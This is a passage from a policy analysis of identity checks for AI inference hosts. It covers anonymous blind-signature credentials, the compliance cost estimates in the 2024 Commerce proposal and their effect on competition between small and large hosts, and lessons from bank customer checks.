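3. The bank signs the disguised number with a key that it uses only for people who have passed both checks.
4. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original serial number. The bank has never seen that number.
5. The customer gives the serial number and signature to the host. The host checks them against the bank's public key, opens an account, and records the number so that nobody can use it again.

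An example with small numbers shows how the device can remove the disguise and still have a valid signature. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The serial number is 5 and the customer's secret number is 2. The device multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the bank. The bank raises 7 to the 7th power, which leaves 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The host cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The bank saw only 7 and 28, and the host sees only 5 and 14, so the two companies cannot match their records without the secret number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the serial number first. Apple has used blind signatures since 2022 to let people skip some of the tests that websites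 use to block bots.

Hackers who broke into the host would find no passports or names from the check. Hackers who broke into the bank would learn who had obtained a credential, but not what anyone had asked a model. The bank could limit each person to a few signatures a month, which would make it harder to open thousands of accounts. The credentials could expire after a month, and anyone added to the sanctions list in the meantime could not obtain another. More elaborate designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These designs can give each person one fixed pseudonym per host, so that a banned customer cannot return under a new one.

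The credential hides only what the identity check would have revealed. If the customer pays with an ordinary card, the host still gets a payment record that can lead to their name, and the IP address or the prompts may also identify them. A borrowed or stolen passport defeats the credential as easily as it defeats an ordinary check. Companies would be harder to cover because someone would have to check who their beneficial owners are and keep that information current.

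If investigators find that an account was used for an attack, they cannot get the customer's name from the credential, even with a warrant and the bank's cooperation. The bank can give them only a list of everyone it has checked. A different design would attach an encrypted copy of the name to each account and give the key to a separate organization, which would decrypt the name only under a court order. Splitting the key between two organizations would make secret misuse harder, but customers' anonymity would still depend on the keyholders being honest and secure.

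Commerce asked for comments in 2024 on privacy-enhancing ways to verify identity, but the draft regulation requires the provider itself to obtain a foreign customer's name and address. A credential that withheld them would not comply. A provider could ask for an exemption and offer anonymous credentials as part of its program against abuse. However, one factor in granting an exemption is cooperation with law enforcement, and the provider would have no names from the identity check to hand over.

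## What it would cost in competition

Large inference hosts could afford identity checks more easily than small ones. The 2024 proposal probably does not cover companies that sell only tokens, so the costs below would arise only if Congress or Commerce placed similar duties on those companies.

### How inference hosts compete

Hosts of the same open-weight model compete on price, speed and convenience. Their prices vary widely for such similar products. *Data Sovereignty AI* (2026), a page by the American host DeepInfra, lists nine sellers of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.15 to $2.15 per million tokens. Token Monopoly's price-comparison page, *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, lists 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. They charge between $91 and $833 a month for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens.

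Prices differ ninefold between hosts, so either customers care about other things too or the most expensive hosts have few customers. Speed is clearly worth something, since Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* offers answers within 24 hours at half the price of immediate ones. Easy sign-up also matters, and an identity check would affect it directly. A developer who can get a key from one host in a minute has little reason to find a passport for another.

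Customers may not stay long either. Using data from the router OpenRouter, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) found that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month. Hosts may lose customers more slowly, because many of those users probably switch to another model on the same host. Still, a host that pays for a check on the first day needs the customer to stay long enough to cover its cost. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* attributes 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's classified token volume to open-weight models, so customers could move much of this traffic to another host without changing models.

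However few customers a host has, it has to pay to design a compliance procedure, train staff and report to the government. It also pays a cost for each new account. The fixed costs would be hardest on small hosts, while the cost per account would matter most to hosts whose customers spend only a few dollars.

### Commerce's estimate and the objections to it

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposal would cost a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Most of the difference comes from the number of companies. For the low figure, the department assumed that 20 of the 25 core cloud providers would need to set up a customer identification program (CIP), because the rest already have something similar. For the high figure, it assumed that all 1,837 companies would need one. The table shows the costs for a single company.

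| Task | Estimated cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the rule | $1,806 | Once |
| Develop a CIP | $9,440 | Once |
| Identify and verify a customer | $39 | For each new account covered |
| Update the CIP | $4,872 to $39,624 | Every year |
| Certify the CIP to Commerce | $1,729 to $3,617 | Every year |
| Teach foreign resellers about the rule | $15,730 | Once, if the company has any |
| Process reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 to $11,000 | Every year, if needed |

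Nearly all of this is staff time, at $118 an hour for operations managers and $157 for lawyers, including overhead. The $39 check is 20 minutes of a manager's work. The estimates leave out new software, secure storage, fees to verification companies and sales lost when customers give up.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that these omissions make the $9,440 estimate far too low. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. The Coalition does not name the member, but the estimate does look low, because sign-up systems built to take card payments would need substantial changes to handle passports and selfies. A host that buys verification from an outside company might spend much less than $1 million.

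The Coalition also disputed Commerce's assumption of 100 to 1,000 new accounts per company each year. This objection is especially strong for inference. A host that checked 100,000 new customers a year at 20 minutes each would spend $3.9 million on about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 17 full-time employees.

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal, according to Friedman, and cost was a common complaint. Some companies said they already had security measures and that more safeguards would be an undue burden, Akin Gump reports. BSA said it would be expensive to have people examine documents in many languages. CCIA predicted that providers would have to withdraw many free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Inference hosts that give new users free credit would face the same problem, since they would pay to check people who might never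 buy anything.

The strongest warnings concerned small companies. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, Voci (2024) called the program "cost prohibitive" for small businesses and new entrants. The Digital Chamber's *Comments on "E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110"* (2024) argued that the small operators whose computers are combined to provide decentralized services often lack the money to comply, and that some have no direct relationship with the customer. A network that ran open-weight models on its members' own machines would have the same problems.

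### When a check pays for itself

A host recovers the cost of a check from what it earns on the customer's tokens. The following calculation uses these inputs:

- **Price (published):** DeepInfra's prices in August 2026.
- **Use (assumed):** three tokens of input for each token of output.
- **Margin (assumed):** the host keeps 20 percent of the price after paying for chips, power and payment processing.
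- **Manual check (published estimate):** Commerce's $39.
- **Automated check (assumed):** $2.

| Model | Average price per million tokens | Tokens needed to cover a $39 check | Tokens needed to cover a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $1.44 | 136 million | 7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.29 | 672 million | 34 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.07 | 2.8 billion | 142 million |

A customer must spend $195 to cover the manual check or $10 to cover the automated one, whichever model they choose. The host would earn $7 from the $35 customer in the earlier example, so it would lose $32 after a manual check and keep $5 after an automated one.

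A host quickly recovers the cost of checking a larger customer. DeepInfra describes a company that uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to review 50,000 contracts a month, which takes 440 million tokens and costs about $119. At a 20 percent margin, the host would recover the cost of even the $39 check during the second month.

But many people who open an account never pay. If only one in four did (another assumption), each paying customer would have to cover four checks, and the required spending would rise to $780 for manual checks or $40 for automated ones. A host could reduce this cost by checking customers only when they wanted to pay, but the 2024 proposal covers free trials and generally requires the check before the account opens.

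Two imaginary hosts illustrate the fixed cost, a small one with $2 million in annual sales and a large one with $200 million. At a 20% gross margin, their gross profits are $400,000 and $40 million. The first two rows of the next table total Commerce's figures for learning about the rule and for developing, updating and certifying a CIP. They exclude the cost of the checks themselves and of the duties concerning resellers and AI training.

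| Fixed cost in the first year | Share of the small host's gross profit | Share of the large host's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| $17,847 (Commerce's low figures) | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| $54,487 (Commerce's high figures) | 13.6% | 0.14% |
| $1 million (the Coalition member's estimate) | 250% | 2.5% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the large host's advantage, since the large host would probably need a more elaborate program. But that program is unlikely to be a hundred times as expensive.

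If Commerce's high figures are right, the small host could cover the fixed cost by raising its prices 2.7 percent, a small change in a market where one host already charges nearly twice as much as another for Kimi K2.6. If the Coalition member is right, the small host would need more than two years' gross profit to cover the cost of setting up the program, before it checked any customers. Even spread over five years, that cost would be equivalent to a 10 percent price increase. Whether a rule would drive small hosts out of business depends mostly on which estimate is more accurate, and nobody seems to have published an independent estimate for inference.

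Small hosts could avoid some of this by selling only through model routers. If the law made routers responsible for checking users, a host would have to identify only a few business customers. But it would depend more on those routers, which could then demand lower prices.

### What banks' experience suggests

Small banks spend proportionately more on compliance. Drew Dahl and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance made up 8.7 percent of noninterest expenses (roughly, operating costs) at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. Those figures cover every kind of banking regulation, so identity checks account for only part of the difference.

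Banks also turn away customers who are expensive to check or likely to attract attention from regulators. In 2018 the U.S. Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because of the extra scrutiny they brought. Inference hosts could likewise refuse everyone from certain countries. An honest developer in São Paulo might then lose access even though the rule only required a check.

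The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking an inference customer. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 people working on reviews, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most eight reviews per employee per month, so the banks were evidently doing much more than comparing a face with a passport. The survey's publisher, Fenergo, sells compliance software to banks.

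On 17 November 2026, Treasury proposed reducing some of the repetition in banks' checks on corporate customers, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*. The proposal would make permanent an existing relief under which banks don't have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opens another account. Banks could still ask for more information when they saw a risk.

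A similar provision would help an inference customer that opens separate accounts with one host for different projects. It would not help a company that uses ten hosts, because each host would still have to check the company's owners. Companies are more likely to use several inference hosts than several banks, since they may want the best price or a backup when one host fails.

The comparison with banking has other limits. People often keep a bank account for years, while an inference customer may spend $5 and never return. Banks are also less likely to lose customers to foreign competitors that skip the checks. Voci points out that governments have agreed on international standards for identifying bank customers, but not for identifying cloud customers. Inference customers can also avoid a provider's checks by running an open-weight model themselves, while bank customers can't replace their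 bank in this way.

ITIF also argues for caution because banks see the transactions they report on, whereas cloud providers generally cannot see what their customers are doing. This is a good objection for rented servers but a weaker one for inference, because the host has to process the prompt and could look for abuse there.

### Where customers would go

BSA, ITIF, the Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all predicted that identity checks would push customers toward foreign providers. BSA was particularly worried that customers would have to wait for verification before using an account. According to Voci, foreign cloud providers generally do not verify identities. None of the four groups measured how many customers would leave, and they were writing about cloud infrastructure. Inference customers could leave more easily, because they have no servers or stored data to move.

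Foreign hosts already charge less than American ones for at least one popular model. In Token Monopoly's comparison, the three cheapest sellers of DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese companies, led by DeepSeek at $91 a month. DeepInfra, the cheapest American host, charges $273. DeepSeek would have charged $365 at the list price the programmer Simon Willison recorded in April 2026, so it appears to have cut its price by about three quarters. Customers who care only about price have therefore had a much stronger reason to leave American hosts than a small compliance charge would give.

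Customers who have stayed presumably want something else. Some may want the quick sign-up, and they would be the first to leave. Others care which country's courts can demand their data. DeepInfra says that hospitals, banks and law firms ask about this before choosing a host, and an American hospital is unlikely to send patient records to China to avoid showing its registration papers. The same concern gives European companies a reason to choose non-American hosts. ITIF expects European governments to treat US identity checks as another reason to distrust American clouds.

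Business customers might find it easiest to move to a large cloud provider. If the 2024 proposal became final, a foreign company that rented servers from such a provider would already have gone through an identity check. The provider could then sell the company tokens through the same account, while an independent host would have to ask for the documents again. A rule meant to stop foreign attackers could therefore help the four companies that, according to Commerce, already dominate the cloud infrastructure market.

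Few customers would switch to running large models themselves. At an assumed $2 an hour, renting one H100 chip costs about $1,460 a month, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 needs several, while the contract-review company pays $119 for its tokens. Buying chips would make sense mainly for companies with enough steady work to keep the chips in use.

All of these movements are predictions. The June 2026 directive, to which Anthropic responded by switching off two models for everyone, provides little evidence about them. There appear to be no published figures on how many customers moved to other companies or later returned. Even good figures would be weak evidence about identity checks, since people lost access whether or not they were willing to show a passport. The shutdown also came only three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's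 top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), so few customers could have come to depend on it. Router data would be more useful. If one of several hosts selling the same model started asking for documents, a router could measure how much of that model's traffic moved to the others.

### How common rules could help

Most hosts might prefer to keep out people who use stolen cards or abuse free credit, but a host that checks its customers currently risks losing sales to rivals that ask fewer questions. A common rule would remove that risk among American hosts, though it would not stop a foreign host from advertising that it asks no questions.

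CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that Commerce go ahead with identity checks for cloud infrastructure customers but leave out the monitoring of AI training for now. It wanted Commerce to develop the rule with cloud providers so that the checks would work without becoming a costly burden.

Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could use those companies instead. That reasoning is persuasive for open-weight models, since a customer rejected by a large host could buy the same model from an exempt one minutes later. Voci suggested a tiered approach that accounts for a company's size and risk. ITIF wanted Commerce to give clear exemptions to companies with good security and place extra duties on those that tolerate abuse. ITIF's approach is better targeted, because a host's size is a poor measure of how carefully it watches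 its customers. But Commerce would have to assess each company, and a small host might struggle to pay for the evidence needed.

Sharing the work may be more practical. The 2024 proposal would let a reseller adopt its supplier's CIP, saving much of the design cost but none of the cost per account. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has studied a "consortium" through which cloud providers might earn an exemption by working together against abuse. If ten hosts the size of the small one above split the cost of a $1 million program equally, each would pay $100,000, or a quarter of a year's gross profit. Large companies would probably have to be kept from setting the consortium's standards to suit themselves.

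Hosts could also share the checks. If ten hosts accepted the result of one $39 check and split the cost, each would pay $3.90, and the customer would have to show their passport only once. An anonymous credential could allow this without giving all ten hosts a copy of the passport.

The security questions that DeepInfra describes offer little support for another possible argument for checks, that verified access would attract business customers. Those questions concern how the host handles data and which courts can demand it, and a host that collected more personal data might have more to explain. OpenAI's voluntary check gives customers a better reason to cooperate, because it unlocks more advanced models. A host selling an open-weight model would struggle to offer the same incentive while its competitors offered that model without a check.
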